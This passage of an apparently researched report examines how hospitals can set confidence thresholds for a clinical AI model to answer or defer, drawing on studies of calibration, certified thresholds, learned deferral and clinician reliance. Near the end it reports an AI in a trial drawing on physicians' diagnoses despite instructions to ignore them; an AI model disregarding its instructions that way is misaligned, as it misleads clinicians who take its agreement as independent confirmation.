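| Cost of an error, in reviews | Clinician never errs | Clinician errs on 5% | Clinician errs on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
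| 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.799 |

As errors become more serious, the threshold approaches 1 − *h*, where *h* is the clinician's error rate, so the model has to be about as accurate as the clinician to answer. When errors are serious, the hospital therefore gains much more from knowing *h* than from estimating the cost of reviews precisely.

The doctors' error rate has to be measured on the cases the model might accept, not on all patients. In an earlier example, doctors were wrong about 15% of all patients but only 3% of those the model accepted. With *L* = 100, an error rate of 15% gives a threshold of 0.84, and 3% gives 0.96. The vendor's 90% threshold would be right if doctors were wrong about 9% of the cases the model might accept.

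The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the model is 96% sure that a patient's chest pain is a muscle strain, with a 3% chance of something harmless (*L* = 10) and a 1% chance of a clot in the lung (*L* = 1,000). The answer passes a threshold of 0.94, but its expected loss is 0.03 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.3 reviews, nearly all of it from the clot. A doctor should see this patient unless doctors would also miss about nine in ten such clots. The hospital therefore needs probabilities for the dangerous alternatives as well as for the model's first choice, but calibration charts for board-style questions usually show only the first choice.

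### Risk-coverage curves

Each threshold *t* gives the hospital a certain coverage and a certain error rate among the accepted cases, known as the selective risk:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(\text{confidence} \ge t), \qquad \text{risk}(t) = P(\text{answer wrong} \mid \text{confidence} \ge t)$$

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes it as a standard way to compare models that can abstain. The 100 invented answers from the start of the report give three points on such a curve.

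| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 5 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 14 | 17.5% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 25 | 25% |

The hospital could accept 75 answers without an error if this model's confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, about 25% of the accepted answers would be wrong, no matter how many the hospital accepted.

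The hospital needs both calibration and ranking, for different reasons. With *L* = 100 and *h* = 5%, the threshold is 0.94, so the model answers the 50 cases in which its confidence is 0.95. But only 90% of those answers are right. The five errors are a loss equivalent to 500 reviews, whereas sending all 50 cases to clinicians would have an expected loss of 300 (50 for the reviews and 250 for the clinicians' own errors). Because the model's confidence was five points higher than its accuracy, it answered cases it should have deferred.

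Recalibration would fix that mistake by lowering the confidence to 0.90, and the hospital would then defer all 100 cases. This would be the right decision, but the model would no longer save any work. Better ranking could let it save work again. If the model still got 75 answers right, and 59 of the 60 answers it was most confident in were right, it could answer those 60 itself.

A hospital that used calibration error (ECE) to choose between the two methods compared in *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) would have picked the worse safeguard. The study trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, to state better confidence scores on questions about medical images. It compared this model with SteerConf, a method that prompts the untrained model in several ways and combines the replies. SteerConf had a much better ECE (0.050 against 0.184), but its AUROC was only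 0.69, compared with 0.93 for the trained model. With a low threshold of 3 on a 10-point scale, SteerConf caught 10% of its errors, while the trained model deferred 11% of the questions and caught half of its errors. Better confidence scores were not the only difference, because training also raised accuracy from about 70% to 80%.

### The main designs

A hospital can organize deferral in several ways, and it may combine them.

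| Design | What it assumes | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Confidence means the same for new patients as it did in the test | Patients change little and the hospital has many local outcomes |
| Certified threshold | New patients resemble the labeled ones in every way that affects the result | The hospital needs a stated limit on errors and can label many cases |
| Learned deferral | Past clinicians' performance predicts that of current ones | Records contain clinicians' own readings and reliable outcomes |
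| Guided deferral | Clinicians can tell good guidance from bad | The available reviewer is not a specialist |
| Decide, ask or defer | The model can recognize which fact is missing | Someone can get the missing fact quickly |
| Sign-off on every case | Clinicians have time for a real check | Errors are serious or local evidence is thin |

### A fixed threshold

The simplest design accepts every answer above a fixed confidence threshold. Chow published early work on this kind of rule in 1957 and 1970, and the vendor proposes a version of it. Its weakness is that the threshold stays the same when the relationship between confidence and accuracy changes.

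Suppose the model answers for 700 of 1,000 patients, and the hospital expects 90% accuracy among them, or 70 errors, based on the vendor's exam chart. If the hospital's different mix of patients reduces accuracy to 80% while the model's confidence stays the same, the number of errors doubles to 140.

Suppose also that preventing one error is worth 20 reviews and that clinicians err on 5% of these cases. The correct threshold is then 0.90. The 140 errors are equivalent to 2,800 reviews, twice the total if clinicians handled all 700 patients, counting both their reviews and their errors. Clinicians still receive the same 300 deferred patients, so the problem doesn't show up in their workload.

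Senoglu and colleagues tested how well a fixed confidence threshold works on unfamiliar cases. They used OmniMedVQA, the set of image questions used in training, to represent a hospital's familiar cases, and MedXpertQA, a much harder set, to represent unfamiliar ones. The model gave a recommendation only when its confidence was at least 6 on the 10-point scale.

On the familiar questions, the trained MedGemma gave about 71 right and 3 wrong recommendations per 100 cases. On the hardest set, the untrained MedGemma gave 76 wrong recommendations per 100 cases, and another small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, gave 80. After calibration training, these numbers fell to 25 and 20.

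This is a large improvement, but it came almost entirely from answering less often. On the hardest set, the trained models' AUROCs were 0.51 and 0.49, so their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy on the whole set was about 23% and 19%, and it was probably similar on the questions they accepted. If so, at least three in four of their remaining recommendations were wrong, and a hospital that tracked only the number of errors would still see a success.

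Fisch and colleagues propose a different safeguard for unfamiliar cases. They train a second model, the selector, to reject cases in which the first model's confidence is unreliable. The goal is calibration among the accepted cases:

$$P(\text{answer right} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{accepted}) = p$$

A selector that judges whether the model's probability is accurate can reject different cases from an ordinary confidence threshold. In one lung cancer example, a model estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of developing cancer. By that estimate, the prediction "no cancer" is only 70% likely to be right, so an ordinary threshold might reject the case. But if the 30% estimate is accurate, a doctor can use it to plan the patient's care, so the selector should keep the case.

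Since nobody knows how future patients will differ, Fisch and colleagues train the selector on many artificially altered versions of the original data. On image classification and lung cancer tasks, this reduced calibration error, averaged over levels of coverage, by 18% to 25% compared with selecting by confidence. They do not promise that it will work for changes unlike the simulated ones. The method also does not settle how confident the model must be to act alone, because even a well-calibrated 70% may be too low.

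### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which the MedAbstain researchers used to measure uncertainty on exam questions, can also put a limit on future errors with local patients. The usual version works as follows:

1. The hospital collects *n* cases with reference diagnoses. For each one, it calculates a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true diagnosis.
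2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off *q*. Here α is the share of misses it will tolerate. With 99 cases and α = 0.10, this is the 90th score.
3. For each new patient, the model lists every diagnosis to which it gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

The list will then include the true diagnosis for at least 90% of new patients on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce longer lists.

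A list with only one diagnosis is not enough reason to let the model act, because the guarantee does not cover those patients separately. Out of 1,000 patients, about 100 may have lists that miss the true diagnosis. If 500 lists contain a single diagnosis and all 100 misses are among them, the model is wrong for 20% of the patients it acts on.

A related method, Learn-then-Test, directly limits the error rate among accepted cases. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, used it to find out how many local labels a hospital would need. They tried 100 thresholds and calculated a cautious upper limit on the error rate for each. Among the thresholds whose upper limit was within the tolerance, they kept the one that accepted the most answers. The method allows a 5% chance that the error rate at the chosen threshold exceeds the tolerance. It divides that 5% among the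 100 thresholds because trying many thresholds makes it easier to find one that looks good by luck.

This caution requires more labeled cases. By an exact binomial calculation, certifying a 5% error rate while testing 100 thresholds takes at least 149 accepted cases with no errors. A hospital that commits to one threshold in advance needs only 59. For a 1% error rate, the numbers are 757 and 299. The vendor could therefore greatly reduce the labeling needed by fixing its threshold before it sees the local results.

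Both methods require exchangeability, which means that swapping labeled cases with new ones would not change the probabilities. Exam questions and patients are not exchangeable, so a hospital cannot use exam questions to certify a threshold, no matter how many it has. Khanmohammadi and colleagues add that a certificate no longer applies after the scanner or case mix changes, and the hospital then has to label cases and certify again.

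The threshold also depends on what the hospital counts as one case. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had five models answer every question, so the five answers to each question were related. When they treated each answer as independent, one method appeared to certify 26.9% of the answers on SLAKE, a set of questions about scans. When they counted each question once, the figure was 6.0%. The threshold that treated answers as independent also exceeded its 20% tolerance on new questions. A hospital would make the same mistake if it counted ten visits by one patient as ten independent cases.

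### How many local labels?

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested nine confidence measures, none trained on medical data, on five open models and three sets of medical image questions. At a tolerance of 20%, with one threshold for all five models, the best measure could certify 11.5% of the answers on SLAKE and none on PATH-VQA, a set about pathology slides.

They then compared two ways a hospital can use the same labels: use all of them to set the threshold, or use half to retrain the confidence measure on local questions and half to set the threshold. With 1,000 SLAKE labels, retraining raised the certified coverage of one measure, a probe of the models' internal activity, from 6.8% to 37.6%. On PATH-VQA, certifying 11.4% coverage took 2,500 labels. With 250 labels or fewer, neither approach certified a common threshold on any set.

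Retraining can waste labels when a single model's confidence is already informative. With 500 labels, Qwen3-VL-8B could answer 48.7% of the SLAKE questions when all the labels were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1% when half were used for retraining. The hospital can try both approaches on the same labels, but should then confirm the better one on new cases.

The study also shows the risk of skipping the certificate. Without one, a threshold can be set at the lowest value that keeps the observed error rate within the tolerance. Across all the tests of single models, thresholds chosen this way exceeded the 20% tolerance on new questions in 409 of 778 cases, or about half, compared with 1 of 210 for certified thresholds. A fixed threshold of 0.8, set without any local labels, exceeded it in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers. These tests overlap, so they provide less evidence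 than their number suggests.

A low ECE again did not predict that a measure would certify more answers. On SLAKE, the measure with the lowest ECE (0.031) certified 7.6% of the answers, while two simple measures based on token probabilities certified 11.5%, even though their scores are not meant as probabilities of being right.

These results all used a tolerance of one error in five, which few hospitals would accept. At 5%, Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not certify any threshold in 462 attempts. However, the models were right only 31% to 72% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. A model that is right 95% of the time would rely far less on its confidence scores to meet a strict tolerance. The questions also came from public benchmarks, and another language model graded the answers. The 1,000 to 2,500 labels are therefore a rough guide, and the vendor's model may need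 fewer.

### Learning where clinicians do better

A fixed threshold uses one value of *h* for every case. Learned deferral uses past cases to estimate where clinicians do better or worse than the model.

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, decides when to use a diagnostic model's reading of a medical image and when to defer to clinicians. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) trained it on the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome for each past case. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the clinicians' decisions would be better than the model's, given how the hospital weighs missed cases against false alarms, and defers to the clinicians if so. CoDoC needs only scores from the diagnostic model, so it works with commercial products that the hospital cannot modify.

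The simpler approach is to try every pair of cut-offs and keep the pair with the best results. Dvijotham and colleagues explain that this often fails on small samples, because many pairs do equally well on the past cases, with no good way to choose among them. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighboring scores, which usually leaves one clear region for deferral. It uses a separate set of cases to decide how much smoothing to apply.

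They tested it on past mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC also saved about 1.4 human readings per woman. These are good results, but training and validation required 60,755 past cases, including 1,198 confirmed cancers. The results also come from replaying old decisions, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. Readers who know they are seeing only the deferred cases may behave differently.

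For tuberculosis screening, CoDoC reduced false alarms with three of five commercial systems. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved results with the other two. Choosing a better threshold can help only if a system's scores contain information about when clinicians would do better.

Other studies suggest that learned deferral can save a lot of work. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty to an earlier learned rule. For fluid around the lungs, the new rule deferred 36% of patients, down from 69%, with the same overall performance. A liver-scan system described in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reduced the number of scans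 radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring, the kind of difference a learned rule can use.

A more recent test was less favorable. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate and the radiologists alone 91.9%. A learned rule that chose between them was also 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small for the rule to learn anything useful.

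The result changed when the rule had a third choice, sending the X-ray to a radiologist together with the AI's reading. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of the decisions going to a radiologist. The type of finding may partly explain this, because the rule did equally well when it knew only which of 14 findings was in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. A hospital could write such a rule as a table showing who should read each finding.

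Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists' readings, because different radiologists had read different X-rays. The rule therefore reflects their average performance rather than any individual's. A hospital whose radiologists differ in skill would need enough readings from each, and would have to update the rule when staff change.

### Passing on the model's reading

Guided deferral sends the clinician the model's opinion along with the case. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built such a system for reading spinal MRI reports. A language model estimates the probability *p* that a report describes a given disorder, and gives its main reason for and its main reason against. The system then measures certainty as

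$$2\,|p - 0.5|,$$

which is 0 at a probability of 50% and 1 at 0% or 100%. It defers the reports with the lowest certainty and includes the two reasons as guidance.

The probability can come from the model's written answer, a probe of its internal activity, or the average of the two. Strong and colleagues trained a smaller model on the checked answers of a larger one, so a hospital could run the system on modest hardware without sending records to an outside company.

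This rule doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. It treats a report with a 10% probability of a disorder as just as certain as one with a 90% probability, although missing the disorder may be much worse than a false alarm. A hospital could correct this by setting separate thresholds for positive and negative answers.

In the threshold formula, guidance changes *h*, the clinician's error rate. If guidance reduces *h* from 10% to 5%, deferral becomes more attractive and the threshold rises by five points. But the system offers guidance on the cases where the model is least reliable. In the example with 100 answers, the model was right on only 45% of its least confident cases. Whether guidance helps there depends on whether clinicians can recognize bad advice, which has to be tested with people. Sun and colleagues suggest that guidance would be most useful at night, when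 the clinician on duty may not be the right specialist.

### Asking before deferring

Sometimes one more fact would settle the matter, and a nurse can get it in a minute. A system with a third option can ask for that fact before it answers or defers. If a question costs *a* and changes the model's probability of being right from *p* to *p*′, asking is worthwhile when

$$a + E\big[\min\{(1-p')L,\ r+hL\}\big] < \min\{(1-p)L,\ r+hL\}.$$

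With *L* = 100, *r* = 1 and *h* = 5%, deferring has an expected loss of 6. A model that is 80% sure should not answer, because answering has an expected loss of 20. Suppose the model can first ask a question, which adds 0.5 to the loss and is equally likely to raise the probability to 99% or lower it to 61%. At 99% the model answers, with an expected loss of 1, and at 61% it defers, with an expected loss of 6. The average is 3.5, or 4.0 with the question included, so asking is better than deferring at once.

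Current models don't seem to choose well on their own between answering and deferring. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 computer-generated cases, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence. Each time, a model could decide, ask for one more fact or defer. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. A hospital that switched models could therefore see a very different workload, even with the same patients and instructions.

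Qwen requested more information in half of the cases where it already had all of it. After a question of its own choosing, it made a diagnosis 68% of the time, and 65% of those diagnoses were correct. After a random question from the same case, it made a diagnosis 57% of the time, and 67% of those were correct. Choosing the question may therefore have led Qwen to make a diagnosis more often without improving its accuracy.

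Yang and Wu also compared this system with one in which Qwen could only decide or abstain. Adding the option to ask a question prevented 14 of the 32 wrong decisions (44%) but also lost 43 of the 105 correct ones (41%), so it removed right and wrong decisions at almost the same rate. Although it turned 15 abstentions into correct diagnoses, the model handled fewer cases itself overall, and the share of cases with a wrong decision hardly changed. The cases were synthetic and Qwen could ask only one question, so a better result is possible in a real conversation. A hospital that wants this design should probably use calibrated probabilities to calculate when to ask, rather than leave the choice to the model.

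Some systems defer by waiting for more information, without passing the case to anyone. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a small model that follows conversations between emergency crews and patients, but cannot ask questions, to suggest a diagnosis once it has enough information. On 60 simulated emergencies, its first suggestion was right 76.7% of the time and came, on average, about a fifth of the way through the conversation. A version of the same model that made a suggestion whenever its confidence passed 0.5 was right only 53.9% of the time, so learning when to make a suggestion clearly improved accuracy. On interviews from medical history-taking exams, DoC's first suggestion was right 51.2% of the time.

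The training rewards explain part of this behavior. The model received 1 point for a right first diagnosis, −4.5 for a wrong one and −1.5 for never giving one. On those rewards alone, making a suggestion pays when

$$p - 4.5(1-p) \ge -1.5,$$

or when *p* is at least 0.55. That may suit a prompt to an experienced crew, but it is far below the 0.94 in the earlier example for a model that acts alone. An emergency medical technician who reviewed DoC's suggestions in all 60 simulations rated 35 sets helpful, 5 neutral and 20 harmful. Hospitals should therefore ask what costs the developer assumed in training, because a learned rule can contain a threshold that nobody has stated.

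### A clinician signs off every case

In the most cautious design, the model prepares work for a physician but never acts on it alone. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* describes a version of the AMIE chatbot that interviews the patient without giving individual medical advice. The chatbot then writes a summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a proposed plan, which a physician reviews before any of it reaches the patient.

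The model's coverage is zero, so the hospital doesn't need a confidence threshold to catch its errors. The hospital can start with this design even without local labels. A physician still has to review every patient, although the prepared summary may shorten each review. The design also depends on the physician checking the work properly, which becomes harder if the model is nearly always right and the queue is long.

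The easier a case is to review, the higher the confidence threshold for letting the model act alone should be. If an error counts as a loss of 10 and clinicians never err, reducing the loss from each review from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95. A good summary that makes review easier can therefore be a reason to let the model act alone less often.

Sign-off can also supply the labels that a certified threshold requires if physicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's for a random sample of patients, and the hospital follows those patients up. The hospital would then know the model's accuracy at each level of confidence and the physicians' error rate on the same cases, which are the two quantities in the threshold formula that an exam cannot provide.

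## Testing what clinicians do with deferred cases

Whether deferral makes patients safer depends partly on what clinicians do with the cases they receive. Many studies estimate its effect without observing anyone handle a deferred case. Researchers collect answers to the same past cases from the model and from clinicians working without it. They then use the model's answer wherever its confidence passes the threshold and a clinician's answer everywhere else. The CoDoC results on mammograms were produced this way.

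The method requires few resources, but it assumes that clinicians would have given the same answers if they had known that a model had deferred. Simpler versions use the clinicians' average accuracy, so they also assume that clinicians do as well on deferred cases as on the others.

### Deferred cases are often harder for clinicians too

Suppose a model accepts 70% of cases and is right on 90% of them, while clinicians working alone are right on 85% of all cases. If they were also right on 85% of the deferred cases, the system's accuracy would be

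0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 85% = 88.5%.

But if the cases that confuse the model also confuse people, clinicians may be right on only 65% of the deferred cases. The accuracy is then

0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 65% = 82.5%.

The system is six points less accurate than expected and 2.5 points less accurate than clinicians alone. Clinicians averaged 85% overall but 65% on the deferred cases, so they must have been right on about 93.6% of the rest. The model now handles those remaining cases and is right on 90% of them.

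The same clinicians see the deferred cases with or without the model, so as long as they answer the same way, those cases cancel out of the comparison:

system accuracy − clinicians' accuracy = coverage × (model's accuracy on accepted cases − clinicians' accuracy on accepted cases)

Here that is 0.70 × (90% − 93.6%), or −2.5 points.

There is some evidence that people and models find the same cases hard. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), clinicians diagnosing patients without AI were right 80% of the time on the questions that a diagnostic model mostly got right, and 63% of the time on those it mostly got wrong.

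Researchers can avoid this mistake by using the answer a clinician actually gave to each deferred case. They still have to assume that deferring a case doesn't affect the clinician's answer.

### What changes when clinicians know that the model deferred

Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states, mostly physicians, with some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The 45 written cases came from real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure (severe trouble breathing). Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians rated how likely each condition was and chose whether to give its standard treatment (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, respectively).

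Each clinician saw nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the model's scores for all three conditions, while the remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Three of these six cases included at least one score that the system would hide.

The researchers built the deferral mechanism by hand, using the known diagnoses. They hid 28 of the 135 scores, choosing ones on which the model was nearly always wrong. The table shows the clinicians' treatment decisions for the conditions behind these 28 scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

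| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% (47–75%) | 50% (36–65%) | 55% (40–69%) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42%) | 41% (31–53%) | 42% (31–53%) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67%) | 55% (28–79%) | 41% (19–68%) |

Showing the wrong scores made clinicians both overtreat and undertreat. Hiding them brought overtreatment back to normal but did not reduce undertreatment. With the wrong scores hidden, clinicians still missed about 35% more of the needed treatments than they did without AI. A simulation that used their unaided answers would not have shown this effect.

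Accuracy alone could also have hidden it. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with the wrong scores shown and 62% with them hidden, which looks like an almost complete recovery. In this condition, missing a needed treatment may be more harmful than giving an unneeded one.

The intervals are wide because the results come from only 28 scores from 23 patients, and some patients were much harder than others. The intervals for missed treatments overlap, but the increase was statistically significant (*P* < .05) because the analysis accounted for differences between patients and between clinicians. The fall in correct decisions from 62% to 55% was not significant. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later errors. Tiredness probably isn't the main explanation, since treatment accuracy rose from 76% to 83% on the conditions where the same group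 saw mostly correct scores.

It isn't clear why deferral led to more missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions whose scores they could see. If so, the effect could be smaller when a model defers the whole case, as the vendor's would. Jabbour and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on a conservation task, in which all-or-nothing deferral reduced the harm from AI errors.

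The mechanism also worked much better than a real one would. It hid every score it needed to, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A confidence threshold would leave some wrong answers visible and hide many more correct ones, so clinicians would benefit less from correct answers.

Experience with AI may help. When the model deferred, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians.

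If a deferral message lowered clinicians' accuracy by seven points in the earlier example, as it may have done here, they would be right on 58% of the deferred cases, and the system would be right on 80.4% of all cases. Under the threshold formula, the model should answer more often when clinicians make more errors, but the hospital should try to fix the message first.

### An unusual mix of cases

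Deferral also changes which cases clinicians see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). When the model deferred 10% of the X-rays, it deferred 38% to 48% of those with a pneumothorax. If the test images had the same prevalence as the training images, 12% to 16% of the deferred X-rays would show one, so a radiologist would see the condition four or five times as often as before.

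A hospital may want to send more of the dangerous cases to a radiologist, but Pesenti and colleagues also found that a lopsided mix can affect people's answers. They asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Depending on the participant, 10%, 50% or 90% of the images were smooth. Participants weren't told the mix or whether their answers were right.

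Participants did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They classified 62% of the smooth galaxies correctly when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when 10% were. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a balanced set of answers and start to doubt themselves after giving the same one many times in a row. In the lopsided groups, participants who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong.

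Radiologists have much more experience and know that most diseases are rare, so they may not react this way. Studies of visual search, including some on mammograms, have found the opposite problem, where people miss targets because the targets are rare. Either way, the hospital could tell clinicians roughly what share of deferred cases turn out to have each serious condition.

### Relying on the model's answers

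Clinician sign-off and guided deferral both depend on clinicians recognizing when the model is wrong.

Clinicians often accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

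That experiment deliberately built trust and then broke it, so the drop may be larger than in everyday use. But training may not prevent it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research by Qazi and colleagues in which biased or overconfident AI output made clinicians less accurate even after training in AI literacy.

A comparison without an unaided group can exaggerate automation bias. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. The AI may have made its mistakes on cases that were harder for everyone, so its suggestions may not have caused the whole difference.

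Clinicians can also trust a model too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists switched to the AI's correct answer in only 10% of the 1,384 cases where their own answer was wrong. They kept their answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but the AI hardly improved their accuracy.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. It improved their performance when the AI was highly confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain.

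Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a disease is 50% likely before the X-ray, and a shadow on the X-ray makes it 80% likely, or 4 to 1. If the radiologist and the AI both reach 80% because of that shadow, the probability is still 80%. A radiologist who treats the two readings as separate evidence would multiply the odds (4 × 4) and get 16 to 1, or 94%.

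Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both. This supports selective deferral but counts against attaching the model's opinion to deferred cases, since those are the cases where the model is uncertain. Sun and colleagues found the opposite in their smaller X-ray dataset, where accuracy rose when some cases went to a radiologist together with the AI's reading. A hospital would have to test with its own staff whether including the AI's reading helps.

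Even when AI assistance helps clinicians, the model may do better alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyzed 8,723 readings from two studies, covering six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone. Neither result shows whether the clinicians caught the model's most dangerous mistakes, though a vendor could cite the first as proof that its product helps doctors and the second as a reason to remove them.

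### Showing clinicians the model's confidence

If clinicians can't tell when the model is wrong, showing them how confident it is might help. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, participants agreed with the AI less often and spent longer on their diagnoses when its confidence scores were low, which was roughly the intended effect. High scores did not significantly increase agreement, but they were associated with slightly worse performance, perhaps because participants relied too much on an AI that was right about 80% of the time.

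A confidence display can only help if the numbers are right. In the first experiment of *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), miscalibrated confidence led to worse decisions, and users had trouble detecting the miscalibration. Users in a second experiment were told how well calibrated the AI was. They became better at recognizing miscalibration but relied on the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve. A hospital therefore can't make up for poor calibration on its patients by adding a warning.

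Telling people a model's overall accuracy does not ensure that they use the model well either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing its answers. If the AI did as well in the experiment as it had before, they could have reached about 76% by copying its answers. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, but the gap between 49.8% and 76% is large.

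Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested asking physicians to judge the AI for themselves. Twenty physicians in Japan read 20 case histories, each with an AI-generated list of 10 possible diagnoses. Half of the lists included the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians had to say whether they thought the list included the correct diagnosis before giving their own.

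The question did not help. These physicians diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, but the difference was not significant. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

The physicians' judgments of the lists are more informative:

| | Physician thought the diagnosis was listed | Physician thought it was not |
|---|---|---|
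| Diagnosis was listed | 87 | 13 |
| Diagnosis was not listed | 64 | 36 |

The physicians were right 61.5% of the time, mainly because they tended to trust the list. When the correct diagnosis was missing, they noticed only 36% of the time. Language models have a similar problem with "none of the above" on altered exam questions. A physician who doesn't know the diagnosis has no easy way to tell that it is missing, and the physicians had only three minutes per case. A hospital that relies on sign-off under similar conditions should not expect physicians to catch most of the cases in which the model left out the right answer.

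### Who should answer first?

A model's answer can't influence a diagnosis that the clinician recorded before seeing it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order matters. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

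| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians, before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| Physicians, AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians, AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The scores are percentages of the available points on a grading scheme that also rewarded good reasoning and next steps, so they are not rates of correct diagnosis. The difference of three percentage points between the two orders was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16).

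This result favors showing the AI's answer first, but it may depend on how good the AI was. The AI did so well on these cases that being influenced by it usually helped. In the second-opinion group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Unlike Dratsch's trial, this one did not deliberately include wrong advice, so it provides little evidence about how either order would work when the model is wrong.

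The physician's diagnoses also influenced the AI's. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group to see how often the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the physician did. When the physician went first, the AI saw the physician's diagnoses and apparently drew on them, despite instructions to ignore them. The physician may then take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation.

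A hospital can prevent both kinds of influence by having the model and the clinician answer separately before either answer is revealed. This takes more of the clinician's time than starting from the model's answer, though the difference in this trial was small. Cases averaged 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the physician first, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

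### Workload and delay

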